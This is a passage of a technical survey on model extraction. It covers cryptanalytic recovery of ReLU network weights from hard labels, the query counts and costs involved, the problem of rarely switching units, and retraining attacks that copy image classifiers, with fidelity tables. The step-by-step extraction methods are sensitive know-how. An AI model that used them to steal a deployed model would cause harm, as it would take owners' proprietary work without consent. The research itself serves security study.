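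*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an algorithm that recovers the network's function exactly, provided its weights are in general position. Roughly, this means that along the lines the algorithm searches, each linear piece is at least δ long and no two pieces have the same formula. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m units, the algorithm then makes on the order of m·log(1/δ) + m·d queries. With 20 units and 64 inputs, m·d is 1,280.

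The condition excludes the isolated peak because the output follows the same formula on both sides of it. When the formulas differ, comparing them at the two ends of an interval shows whether there is a boundary in between, and binary search finds it. Adding a random number of size up to 2^(−d) to each weight almost always creates such differences, which is why Daniely and Granot call the condition mild. But with d = 64 inputs, these changes are around 10^(−20), while standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. The guarantee assumes that the server's outputs are precise enough to show the differences.

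Daniely and Granot also prove that theft is efficient for networks with two hidden layers, provided that the first has no more units than there are inputs and that the output responds to a change in any of those units. The output usually does so if the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many units as the first. For exact outputs, theft is infeasible in the worst case with six hidden layers, which leaves a gap between two and six. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues link closing this gap to an old open question, how few layers a circuit needs to compute a pseudorandom function.

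Neither algorithm works with hard labels. Numerical outputs let the thief measure the slope around any point, even far from the decision boundary. Labels show only where the boundary lies, so the thief can detect a hidden unit only where it bends the boundary. Labels also don't reveal the output's scale. Attacks that recover the weights of trained networks from labels have to work around the same limits.

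### Keyed functions and trained networks

People can disagree about how much these theorems matter for an ordinary classifier. On one reading, they rule out a general extraction method, because a method that efficiently copied every network with six hidden layers would break the Diffie–Hellman assumption, on which much of modern cryptography relies. Any proof that an attack on deep networks is efficient must therefore include a condition that excludes keyed functions.

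A network doesn't need to be unusually large to compute a keyed function. ReLU units can simulate any logic circuit, with about one unit per gate plus some to carry values forward. For two bits a and b, AND is max(0, a + b − 1), and XOR is a + b − 2·max(0, a + b − 1). A standard cipher such as AES takes tens of thousands of gates, so a network with millions of weights could contain one and still have room for its ordinary task.

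The other reading is that a trained network is not a cipher with a secret key, so the theorems have no bearing on it. The best evidence comes from successful thefts. No efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function noticeably better than chance, yet the copies that Tramèr and colleagues trained on about 108,000 labels agreed with small neural networks on 99.2% of test inputs, so those networks were not pseudorandom functions. Training also gives a reason to expect this, because the owner found the weights by running an efficient algorithm on labelled examples, and a thief with similar inputs can run the same algorithm on the target's labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that the difficult inputs in lattice-based hardness results are encrypted random messages, and that the theorems don't imply that practical networks are impossible to learn.

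Both readings can be right, but at different levels of accuracy. Suppose a network with two classes labels 99% of natural inputs by a rule that is easy to learn and the other 1% by a pseudorandom function. An efficient thief can reach a fidelity of 99.5% by copying the easy part and guessing the rest, but can't do noticeably better. An owner could add such a pseudorandom part on purpose, but honest customers would then get effectively random labels on 1% of their inputs, and the thief would still get a good copy.

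Whether ordinary training leaves part of a network hard to copy is a question about average-case hardness. No single network can be hard for every thief to copy, because some program outputs exactly that network without making any queries. A theorem that covers every thief therefore needs a distribution over networks, such as the one that random starting weights and random training data produce. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same point about fixed targets in general, for which a hardness result can only cover particular algorithms and models.

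Daniely and Vardi cite their 2020 result that networks with one hidden layer can be hard to learn from random examples even if their weights are drawn at random from a natural distribution. The result assumes that no efficient algorithm can certify that certain random logic puzzles have no solution. But a thief who can choose inputs and see exact numerical outputs can efficiently learn any network of this depth with the algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka. Neither result settles whether these networks are hard to learn when the thief can choose inputs but sees only labels.

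Learning can remain hard even when the inputs resemble natural data, which researchers often assume lie near a manifold, a surface of much lower dimension than the input space. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) extends the cryptographic hardness of learning networks with one hidden layer to inputs on such a surface, again for random examples.

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, look for the property that makes practical targets learnable. They study tree tensor networks, a simplified model that can represent some targets, such as parities, that gradient descent can't learn in polynomial time. They proved that for every target the model can represent, any local minimum (a setting of the weights that no small change improves) with the smallest possible weights is also a global minimum,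 meaning that no other setting does better. For parity, the obstacle they found is instead a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat although a way down exists. It becomes flatter as the number of inputs grows, and they conjecture that other hard targets cause similar saddle points. The property that separates practical targets from worst-case ones is still unknown, so the belief that trained networks are easy to copy rests on experience with particular networks.

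## Can a network's weights be recovered exactly from labels?

Cryptographers have recovered the weights of small trained ReLU networks from hard labels alone, using billions of labels per network. They treat the network as a kind of cipher and its weights as the secret key, since networks and ciphers both alternate linear steps with simple nonlinear ones. The recovered weights may differ from the originals, but only by reordering, rescaling and other changes that leave every label the same. Researchers disagree about whether the number of queries stays manageable as networks get deeper.

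### Where the boundary bends

A ReLU unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network's scores are linear in the input, so the decision boundary between two classes is flat. The boundary bends where it meets a surface on which some unit switches, because the formula for the scores changes there. Suppose that, over the inputs being considered, a network outputs x₂ − max(0, x₁ − 1) and the label is 1 when this is positive. The boundary runs along x₂ = 0 until x₁ reaches 1 and then climbs at 45°. The unit switches at the corner (1, 0), and an attacker can find that corner using only the labels around it.

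For a unit in the first hidden layer, the switching surface is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, so finding the hyperplane gives the unit's weights and offset up to a common factor. One bend in the boundary is almost enough to do this. Each flat piece of the boundary has a normal, the direction perpendicular to it, and switching the unit on adds a multiple of w to that normal. The weight vector is therefore a combination of the normals on the two sides of the bend.

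For example, a classifier with four inputs might have a decision boundary that bends where a first-layer unit with weights w switches on or off, with normals (1, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0, −1) on the two sides. Labels reveal normals only up to scale, so w could be any linear combination of the two. If the same unit causes another bend, with normals (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1, −1), then w must also be a combination of those. Only the direction (1, 2, 0, −1) fits both bends. With four or more inputs, two bends caused by different first-layer units almost never share such a direction, so the thief can also tell which bends come from the same unit.

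The switching surface of a second-layer unit is bent in the input space, because it folds wherever a first-layer unit switches, but it is flat in the space of the first layer's outputs. A thief who knows the first layer can calculate those outputs and repeat the analysis on them, working through the network one layer at a time. Each bend gives less information than it did in the first layer, because a unit that is off outputs 0, so the bend gives no information about the weight attached to it. If each of 256 units is on half the time, eight bends leave one weight unseen on average, and fifteen show all of them with probability above 99%.

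An attacker cannot tell from a unit's switching surface alone which side activates the unit, because w and −w define the same hyperplane. A layer of 256 units therefore has 2^256 possible sign combinations, and the attacker needs the right one before moving on to the next layer.

### What one bend costs

On a single flat piece of its decision boundary, the network behaves like a linear classifier, so the thief can find the normal as if stealing a halfspace, using about one label per binary digit of each of the normal's d components. For a 28 × 28 image, d = 784, so finding one normal to 40 binary digits per component takes about 31,000 labels. A bend has two normals, which together take about 2 · 784 · 40 = 62,720 labels, or about $6 at Amazon's 2016 price.

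This estimate leaves out the labels that the thief uses to look for the bend. It can't be far too high, though, because counting caps on the sphere gives a minimum of 31,321 labels for finding an unknown direction in 784 dimensions to within a distance of 2^(−40). The 40 binary digits of precision are an assumption. The thief needs far more precision than a copy with good fidelity would, because errors in one layer's weights distort the calculated inputs of every later layer.

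### From exponential to polynomial time

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to Eric Baum, who in the early 1990s gave a polynomial-time algorithm for learning networks of up to four units from the labels of inputs it chose. The first attack in the recent series, by Chen, Dong and others in 2024, made a polynomial number of queries but tried every combination of signs, so its running time was exponential. It handled only two classes and certain architectures, and the largest networks it recovered had four hidden units.

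Carlini and colleagues replaced the search over signs with a statistical test. Starting from a bend, the thief follows the boundary away from the unit's switching surface in both directions and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a unit in a later layer. The boundary tends to bend sooner on the side where the unit is on, because there the unit's changing output reaches the later layers.

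By a rough calculation, a step that changes the unit's weighted sum by η also changes each of the other d units in the layer by about η/√d, for a total change of length η. On the side where the unit is on, its own change increases the length to √2·η, about 1.4 times as much. In experiments the ratio was about 1.2. A single comparison can easily be wrong, so the thief takes a majority vote over many bends. If the correct side wins 55% of the comparisons, about 920 bends are enough for 99% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality. If it wins 65%, about 100 are enough.

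Carlini and colleagues claimed that with this test, the attack takes a polynomial number of queries and polynomial time. They noted that it fails if some unit does not affect the boundary, or if a system of equations has no unique solution, but considered both unlikely in normally trained networks.

Their main experiment used a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 units and one of 64, ten classes and 935,370 parameters. It classified 52% of test images correctly, which is typical for this design. Recovering the weights up to sign, usually to 18 or more binary digits, took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors. Finding the signs took about another 8.5 hours, and all 832 were correct. Trying every combination of signs on this network would have taken on the order of 2^256 steps.

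The experiment tested each step of the attack but did not steal the network from labels alone. To save time, the program calculated the boundary's normals from the network's own weights. It also treated the earlier layers as known exactly. The 16 hours do not include sorting the bends by unit, and comparing a million bends pair by pair would have taken weeks. The matching test accepts roughly one wrong pair in a million, so half a trillion pairs would produce about 500,000 false matches. The attack therefore looks for groups of bends that all match one another.

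Carlini and colleagues do not report a total number of labels. By the estimate above, one bend of a network with 3,072 inputs takes about 246,000 labels. The attack needed a few thousand bends for the early layers and up to millions for the later ones. A million bends would take about 250 billion labels, which would cost $25 million at Amazon's 2016 price.

### Units that almost never switch

The claim that the query count is polynomial depends on finding bends for every unit in a reasonable number of searches. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) tested this on deeper networks. If a unit is on for a share p of the inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1−p). This probability is 0.5 for p = 0.5, about 0.002 for p = 0.999 and about 0.000002 for p = 0.999999. The attack starts its searches from random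 inputs, so the thief should rarely find the bends of a unit that rarely changes state.

They trained 20-layer networks with 256 units per hidden layer, five on the handwritten digits of MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST's small pictures of clothing. Average test accuracy was 94.7% on MNIST and 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST. For each layer, they fed in random Gaussian inputs and recorded the lowest probability of any unit being on and the lowest probability of any unit being off. Both fell roughly exponentially with depth. They then searched for a million bends and counted how many belonged to each unit. In every layer, a unit's share of the bends was closely proportional to 2p(1−p), where p is the probability that the unit is on. This also held in an untrained network with random weights.

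Suppose that a unit with p = 0.5 accounts for one bend in 5,000, which is plausible for a network with about 5,000 units. A unit with p = 0.999999 then accounts for one in 1.25 billion. At 62,720 labels per bend, the thief would need about 78 trillion labels to find one of that unit's bends, and a single bend does not determine the unit's weights.

Ito and colleagues concluded that the number of queries the attack needs grows exponentially with the network's depth. Their evidence is a trend measured in particular networks, using a search that starts from Gaussian inputs. It does not prove that every attack needs that many queries. A method that could steer towards rarely switching units might find them much sooner, though steering is hard without knowing where those units switch.

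Some units have no switching surface. Every first-layer unit with nonzero weights has one if the thief may send any real numbers as inputs, because the unit is off for some of them. But a deeper unit can compute max(0, a + b + 1), where a and b are outputs of earlier ReLU units and so never negative. This unit is on for every input and never causes a bend, so even an unlimited number of labels does not reveal its individual weights.

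The polynomial and exponential claims therefore rest on different assumptions. The number of queries is polynomial if no unit's switching probability is extremely small, and it grows exponentially with depth if the smallest switching probability shrinks exponentially. Carlini and colleagues had already run into this problem with only four hidden layers, where they needed very many bends to recover the last few weights because some units were almost always off. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, because then no efficient attack can copy every network with five hidden layers.

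### What one missing unit does to the next layer

The thief can leave out a unit that is always off, because its output is 0. But a unit that is always on passes a changing signal to the next layer, and a thief who never sees the unit switch has to work without that signal.

Suppose a unit in the next layer switches where z₁ − 2z₂ + z₃ = 0, and the thief has missed the always-on unit that outputs z₃. Suppose also that, across the bends the thief has found, z₃ changes on average by half as much as z₁. The equation 1.5z₁ − 2z₂ = 0 then fits the bends best, so the thief infers the weights (1.5, −2) instead of (1, −2), an error of about 10° in direction. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Collecting more bends does not remove it, because the new bends contain the same correlation.

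Ito and colleagues proved an upper bound on the angle between the true weights and those estimated with a unit missing. The bound is zero only in special cases, for instance if the missing unit's correlations with the other units cancel exactly once weighted by the true weights. They then left out one always-on unit in the ninth layer of trained networks and estimated the tenth layer's weights from up to 50 bends per unit. The measured error was close to the bound and levelled off as they added bends.

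The error was smaller in wider networks. Over widths from 16 to 256 units, 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle, scaled as width^−1.1 on MNIST and width^−1.5 on Fashion-MNIST. A simple model explains most of this. If the true weights point in a random direction in d dimensions, their component along any fixed direction is about 1/√d, so θ is of order 1/√d. Since 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, it is of order 1/d. The thief can't use this to reduce the error, because the target's width is fixed. The errors in the tenth layer also affect the calculation of the eleventh layer's inputs, and the test for whether two bends belong to the same unit may stop working.

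### Recovering the missing unit from the layer above

Ito and colleagues also proposed a repair, which they call cross-layer extraction. A unit that is always on never uses its ReLU, so its output is a linear function w·y + b of the previous layer's outputs y. In the example, the next-layer unit switches where

z₁ − 2z₂ + w·y + b = 0.

This surface is flat in the coordinates z₁, z₂ and y, all of which the thief can calculate. The thief can then use the bends of the next-layer unit, which are much easier to find, to recover the weights 1 and −2 and the missing unit's weights w, all up to a common factor.

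If the layer has k always-on units, the thief can recover only one mixture of their weights from each unit in the next layer. The thief needs at least k such mixtures to find the space that the k weight vectors span, and does not learn the individual vectors. The copy uses any k vectors that span the same space and leaves out the ReLU for those units.

They tried this on networks trained on MNIST with 64, 128 and 256 units per hidden layer. The networks' fourth layers had 1, 2 and 13 always-on units respectively. In each case the number of independent mixtures equalled the number of always-on units, and the largest angle between the recovered space and the true one was around 10^(−8). Recognizing that bends belong to the same unit is harder than before, because two bends are often not enough. It took three at a time in the two wider networks and four in the narrowest. These tests used bends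 without measurement error, so Ito and colleagues describe both their attack and the one by Carlini's group as entirely theoretical.

The repair does not recover the individual weights, offsets and signs of the always-on units, or the network's behaviour on the rare inputs that switch one of them off. If n units are each off with probability at most ε and m units are each on with probability at most ε, the copy agrees with the target with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. With 100 such units in total and ε = 0.000001, the two agree on at least 99.99% of inputs.

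That percentage applies to Gaussian noise, the input distribution used in the search. A unit that stays on for a billion noise images may switch off for many handwritten digits. A thief who wants high fidelity on digits would have to check the units on digits. If a unit switches there, it would be better to start the search for its bends from natural images than from noise.

### Complete thefts from labels alone

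Until 2026, nobody had carried out all the steps on a trained deep network using only labels. In a later version of their paper, Carlini's group added a complete label-only attack on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that this network's weights were not trained. Its designers made the weight vectors perpendicular to one another and set the offsets so that each unit was on for about half of the sampled inputs. In such a network, moving along the boundary on a unit's off side changes nothing in later layers, which makes the sign test far easier than in a trained network.

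Ito and colleagues found a way to determine the signs without any additional labels. The normal on the on side of a bend equals the normal on the off side plus a multiple of w. Whether that multiple is positive or negative, it tends to move the normal further from being perpendicular to w, so over many bends the angle between the normal and w varies more on the on side. The earlier layers stretch and squeeze the input space, which blurs this difference, so the method first corrects for that distortion and for directions that many units in the layer share. Under a simplified model, the variance of the cosine of the angle is then three times as large on the on side, and about 45 bends are enough to separate the two sides by three standard errors.

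They tested the method on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 units, using 50 bends per unit. It got 506 of 510 signs right in layers two to five. On the same bends, the distance test from Carlini's group got 337 right, even with direct access to the network's weights. Guessing would get about 255. The distance test needs hundreds of bends per unit.

In the first layer, one bend in the decision boundary is enough to determine the sign of a unit's weight vector w. On the side where the unit is off, the boundary's normal is a combination of the other 127 units' weights, which span at most 127 of the 784 input dimensions. On the side where the unit is on, the normal also includes w, which almost always points outside that span, so the two sides can be told apart.

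In deeper layers, the attack can also mistake bends caused by a unit in the next layer, or bends that lie on the same flat piece of the boundary, for signs of a unit in the current layer. To rule out these false units, it uses each candidate's supposed weights to predict where else the boundary should bend, and queries the network there. When a unit in the previous layer is off wherever the target unit switches, the bends carry no information about the weight between the two units. The attack recovers such weights from the next layer, much as it would for an always-on unit.

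With these additions, Ito and colleagues stole four trained networks from labels alone. Each had 784 inputs, ten classes and 16 units per hidden layer, so a network with four hidden layers had about 13,500 parameters and one with six had about 14,100.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Bends collected | Labels | Cost at Amazon's 2016 price | Same label as target on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
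| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | $530,000 | 98.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | $530,000 | 100.0% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | $10.6 million | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | $10.6 million | 99.7% |

The attack used nearly all of its labels to collect the bends. Computing the weights from them, up to sign, then took between 25 seconds and 66 minutes. The attack recovered every hidden unit that was on for more than 1% of Gaussian inputs. Each recovered weight vector, scaled to length 1, was within 0.00001 of the true one.

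By these counts, the attack used about 265,000 labels per bend, four times the estimate of 62,720. The estimate leaves out the labels spent following the boundary until it bends and any extra precision, which may explain the difference. The total is also about 80,000 times the theoretical minimum. Counting caps for all 64 hidden units of a four-layer network gives a minimum of about 220,000 bits at this precision, or 67,000 labels with ten classes.

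Part of the excess comes from rarely seen units. Fifty bends per unit were usually enough to determine the signs, but Ito and colleagues collected about 310 per hidden unit for four layers and 4,200 for six. They chose these numbers, so the twentyfold increase doesn't measure how the number of queries needed grows with depth. The increase is consistent with their earlier finding that the rarest units get rarer in deeper layers, though they reported that trend for networks 16 times as wide.

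The agreement figures come from 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs, which look nothing like digits or clothes. They show that the copy reproduces the network over a wide region of the input space, but they don't measure how often the two agree on the images the network was trained to classify. The attack left out units that were on for at most 1% of the noise inputs, and those units might respond to many real images.

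None of the four networks had a unit that was always on, so the repair for such units has not been tested in a complete theft. The attack also assumes that the thief knows the number of layers and the number of units in each, and that every layer is fully connected with ReLU units. The server must accept any real numbers as input and calculate with high precision. A binary search to 40 binary digits ends with steps of about one part in a trillion, but an image service that accepts 256 brightness levels per pixel allows no step smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A thief could not measure the normals this way through such a service.

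## Why does copying a network in practice take a different number of queries from the theory?

Ito and colleagues needed billions of labels to recover the weights of networks with about 13,500 parameters. A thief who only wants a copy that gives the same answers most of the time can train a new network on the target's answers, which takes far fewer queries even for much larger targets. With 250 queries, Jagielski and colleagues made a copy of an image classifier with about 1.5 million weights that gave the same label as the original on 89% of test photographs. The theoretical minimum in the worst case for that many weights is about five million labels. But when the thief trained only on the queried images, halving the disagreement took about four times as many queries, whereas halving the error of a stolen linear classifier takes only about d more labels.

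### Counts from published attacks

The networks that Tramèr and colleagues copied in 2016 had only about 1,000 weights each. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried the same approach on much larger image classifiers, and their copies did no better than guessing. They then sent photographs unrelated to the target's task, trained on the answers, and reported that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30. Their targets returned a probability for every class. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, copied classifiers using only the labels they returned, without the target's training data, on tasks with up to 100 classes.

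Query counts from different studies are hard to compare because researchers have no standard way to design or evaluate these attacks (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*). *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists 44 earlier attacks on image classifiers. Only 13 of the 44 studies used targets that return nothing but a label, and only seven of those 13 measured fidelity. Most of the 44 measured only the copy's task accuracy. The counts below therefore include some attacks in which the thief saw probabilities, among them two from *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), which used artificial images.

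| Study and task | Weights in target | Worst-case floor, in labels | Inputs | Answers | Queries | Accuracy, target → copy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, SVHN | 1.5 million | 4.8 million | target's training images | probabilities | 250 | 97.4% → 95.8% | 96.4% |
| Same, CIFAR-10 | 1.5 million | 4.8 million | target's training images | probabilities | 250 | 95.8% → 88.0% | 88.8% |
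| Same, CIFAR-10 | 1.5 million | 4.8 million | target's training images | probabilities | 4,000 | 95.8% → 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Same, ImageNet (top five classes) | 193 million | 200 million | public photographs | probabilities | 130,000 | 97.2% → 86.2% | 88.2% |
| Same, ImageNet (top five classes) | 193 million | 200 million | public photographs | probabilities | 1.3 million | 97.2% → 94.3% | 96.2% |
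| *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, CIFAR-10 | – | – | artificial images | probabilities | 5,000 | 93.9% → 88.8% | – |
| Same, ImageNette | – | – | artificial images | probabilities | 1,000 | 92.2% → 83.9% | – |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, no defence | – | – | natural images | labels | 50,000 | 92.7% → 83.8% | – |
| Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, no defence | – | – | artificial images | labels | 8 million | – → 84.7% | – |

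(A dash marks an unknown figure. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, ImageNet a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNette a ten-class subset of ImageNet.)

The floors come from the VC dimension of the hardest 13-layer ReLU networks with the same number of weights. For an error of 10%, they are about 3.2 labels per weight with ten classes and about 1.1 with 1,000. They apply only to a thief who sees labels rather than probabilities. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, every study that compared the two got better copies from probabilities, so the thieves in the first seven rows would probably have needed more queries with labels alone.

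The experiments of Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that this would hardly close the gap. Their three targets were CIFAR-10 networks that returned only labels, one with about 5 million weights and two with about 21 million. The theoretical minimums for networks of these sizes are 16 million and 67 million labels, but the thief had at most 45,000, less than one label per hundred weights. Oliynyk and colleagues report that even a thief with no natural images could make an effective copy with fewer queries than the target had training images, and that these copies did about as well as earlier ones made with a hundred times as many queries.

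### From 250 queries to 4,000

Jagielski and colleagues measured the fidelity of their copies at three query budgets, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate. The targets were networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and the thief had the same training images without their labels. The thief either trained only on the queried images or used MixMatch, which also learns from unlabelled images by guessing their labels. The percentages below are the share of test images on which copy and target disagreed, averaged over five runs.

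| Task and method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries | Fitted exponent a, for error ∝ q^(−a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, queried images only | 46.4% | 26.0% | 12.6% | 0.47 |
| SVHN, queried images only | 20.5% | 10.1% | 5.3% | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 11.2% | 8.6% | 6.0% | 0.22 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 3.6% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0.15 |

If the number of queries grew as log(1/ε), every additional 750 queries would divide the error by the same factor. In the first row, going from 250 queries to 1,000 divides the error by 1.78. Another 3,000 queries should divide it by 1.78 four more times, leaving 2.6%, but the measured error is 12.6%. The same calculation predicts 0.6% for SVHN, where the measured error is 5.3%, and 3.0% for MixMatch on CIFAR-10, which is half the measured error.

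A power law fits the first two rows well. The error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of queries, so the number of queries grows roughly as 1/ε². A tenfold reduction in disagreement would take between 110 and 135 times as many queries. The error of the ImageNet copies in the same study falls at a similar rate. When all answers were probabilities and no extra unlabelled images were used, increasing the queries from 130,000 to 1.3 million reduced the disagreement from 15.8% to 5.4% for a smaller copy and from 13.6% to 3.8% for a larger one, which gives exponents of 0.47 and 0.56.

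The rate therefore looks polynomial, though three points per curve are too few to determine its exact form. The MixMatch error on CIFAR-10 falls by 2.6 percentage points with each fourfold increase in queries, so a straight line against log q fits those results better than a power law. That line must flatten before the error reaches zero. These data also don't show whether a thief who sees only labels would get the same exponent.

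The classical bound for random examples has a better rate, since it grows only as 1/ε. But its guarantee applies only once the number of labels reaches a multiple of the VC dimension, so it doesn't cover 4,000 labels.

A linear classifier on the same 3,072 input numbers needs roughly 3,072·log2(1/ε) labels, which is about 10,000 at an error of 10% and 20,000 at 1%. According to the CIFAR-10 power law, the trained copy needs about 6,600 queries for 10% disagreement and about 890,000 for 1%. The two formulas give the same count at an error of about 8%, so a network can take fewer queries than a linear classifier to copy roughly but many more to copy closely. The crossing point is approximate because the formulas measure error on different inputs.

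### The same copies on photographs and on noise

One reason for the low counts is that researchers judge a copy on natural inputs. Jagielski and colleagues isolated this effect in an experiment they designed to answer another question. Their target network, trained on the small clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, had a test accuracy of about 90%. They queried it to label a training set, trained ten copies on the answers, and compared the labels on three kinds of input.

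| Inputs | Fidelity of the copies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.4% |
| Test images altered to mislead the target | 67.1% |
| Uniform random noise | 60.2% |

The copies and the queries were the same in all three rows, so only the choice of inputs can explain the difference. Disagreement was six times as high on noise as on pictures of clothing. A worst-case theorem must cover the noise too, because it lets an adversary choose the inputs.

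The opponent can make copying much harder by choosing the target as well. Jagielski and colleagues prove that if each input number can take p values, some networks with one hidden layer of 3k units take on the order of p^k queries to copy exactly, even if the thief sees exact numerical outputs. With 256 brightness levels and k = 3, a network with nine hidden units can require about 17 million queries. As in the single-positive-point problem, this network outputs zero except at one combination of values in three pixels, so a copy that always outputs zero agrees with it on nearly all photographs.

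### How much chance limits a retrained copy

The Fashion-MNIST experiment tested how closely any retrained copy can follow its target. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. Even with both fixed, calculations on a graphics processor can differ slightly between runs. Two networks trained on the same answers can therefore disagree on some inputs, and a copy's label for those inputs depends on chance as well as on the target's answers.

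Jagielski and colleagues controlled the starting weights and the order of the images separately and repeated each setting ten times.

| What the copy shared with the target | Test images | Altered images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and image order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Image order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

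On test images the four settings are within 0.6 points of one another. An attacker who knew the target's random choices would gain almost nothing there, and only five to eight points on the other inputs. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity. Later researchers have repeated the figure, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) gives it as the highest fidelity a retrained copy reached when the attacker knew all the training data and settings.

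The 93.4% figure is too low to be a general ceiling on fidelity. In the same study, retrained copies reached 94.0% fidelity on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. On Fashion-MNIST itself, Jagielski and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which fidelity rose from 95% to 96.5% when the thief could also see how the target's output responds to small changes in the input. The 93.4% comes from one network, one training method and one set of queries. That experiment didn't vary the number of queries, so it doesn't show whether more labels would have reduced the disagreement.

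Oliynyk and colleagues found that copies reproduce a target's correct labels much better than its mistakes, so a more accurate target allows higher fidelity. This explains why the ceiling differs between tasks. The CIFAR-10 figures from Jagielski's group allow a check of this. Let s be the share of test images on which copy and target make the same mistake, and r the share on which the copy is right and the target wrong. Fidelity is the share that both get right plus s, and the copy's accuracy is the share that both get right plus r. With 4,000 queries and MixMatch, fidelity was 93.99% and accuracy 93.29%, so s − r is 0.70 points. The target was wrong on 4.25% of the images, so s + r is at most 4.25 points. The copy therefore made the same mistake as the target on between 0.70% and 2.48% of the images.

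The copy therefore repeated between 16% and 58% of the target's mistakes but matched at least 95.6% of its correct answers. For SVHN, the copy repeated between 20% and 60% of the mistakes and matched at least 98.6% of the correct answers. The mistakes are somewhat like the hard-to-learn part of the mixed network in the discussion of pseudorandom functions, although no one has suggested that they are truly unpredictable.

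High fidelity is also weaker evidence of successful theft than it seems. A person who labelled every CIFAR-10 test image correctly, without querying this target, would agree with it on 95.75% of the images, more than the 4,000-query copy did.

### What the labels add when the thief has data

Shafran and colleagues used image and language tasks, including CIFAR-10 and MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to test how much the target contributes to such a copy. They varied how much of the target's own kind of data the thief had, and compared copies trained on the target's labels, on its full probabilities and on the true labels from the data set. The thief's access to data from the target's distribution mattered more than any other factor, including the strategy for choosing queries. They conclude that the attacks work best for someone who already has the data, so a thief often saves less than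 the cost of both collecting and labelling data, the saving that researchers usually assume.

Jagielski and colleagues used an ImageNet experiment to measure how much the target's labels still help. The target was a network with 193 million weights that its owners had trained on a billion private photographs. The thief had ImageNet photographs, whose correct labels are public. They trained one set of copies on the public labels, which took no queries, and another on the target's answers to the same photographs. The table gives the fidelity on the top five classes.

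| Copy | Photographs | Public labels, no queries | Target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 130,000 | 82.95% | 84.18% |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 130,000 | 84.96% | 86.36% |
| ResNet-v2-50 | 1.3 million | 93.93% | 94.64% |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 1.3 million | 95.11% | 96.24% |

Querying the target raised fidelity by between 0.7 and 1.4 points. Using ten times as many photographs raised it by about ten points, whichever labels the thief used. In the last row, 1.3 million queries removed less than a quarter of the disagreement that remained without any queries. The target is right on most of these photographs, so its labels mostly match the public ones.

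A thief whose photographs have no labels gains more, but at most what it would cost to have people label them. At the price Shafran and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, four cents an image, labeling by hand would cost $10 for the 250 labels of the MixMatch attack and $160 for 4,000 labels. Because the target is right about 96% of the time, hand labels should train a copy about as good. The attack with the fewest queries therefore saves the thief the least money. Even if a target returned only labels and charged two and a half cents in total for the 250, the thief would save less than $10.

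This comparison assumes that a person can give the right answer. Nobody can tell from looking at an applicant what a particular lender's model would decide, so a thief who wants those decisions has to query the model. A thief who wants to copy the target's mistakes also has to query it, and the arithmetic above suggests that retraining recovers only some of them.

### Unlabelled data and pretrained features

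The CIFAR-10 and SVHN attacks with and without MixMatch used the same targets and the same numbers of queries, so comparing them isolates the effect of unlabelled data. With 250 queries on CIFAR-10, adding unlabelled images cut the disagreement between the copy and the target from 46.4% to 11.2%. Training only on queried images left more disagreement than that even with 4,000 queries. By the fitted power laws, matching the 250-query MixMatch copy without unlabelled images would take about 5,200 queries on CIFAR-10 and about 8,700 on SVHN, or about 20 and 35 times as many.

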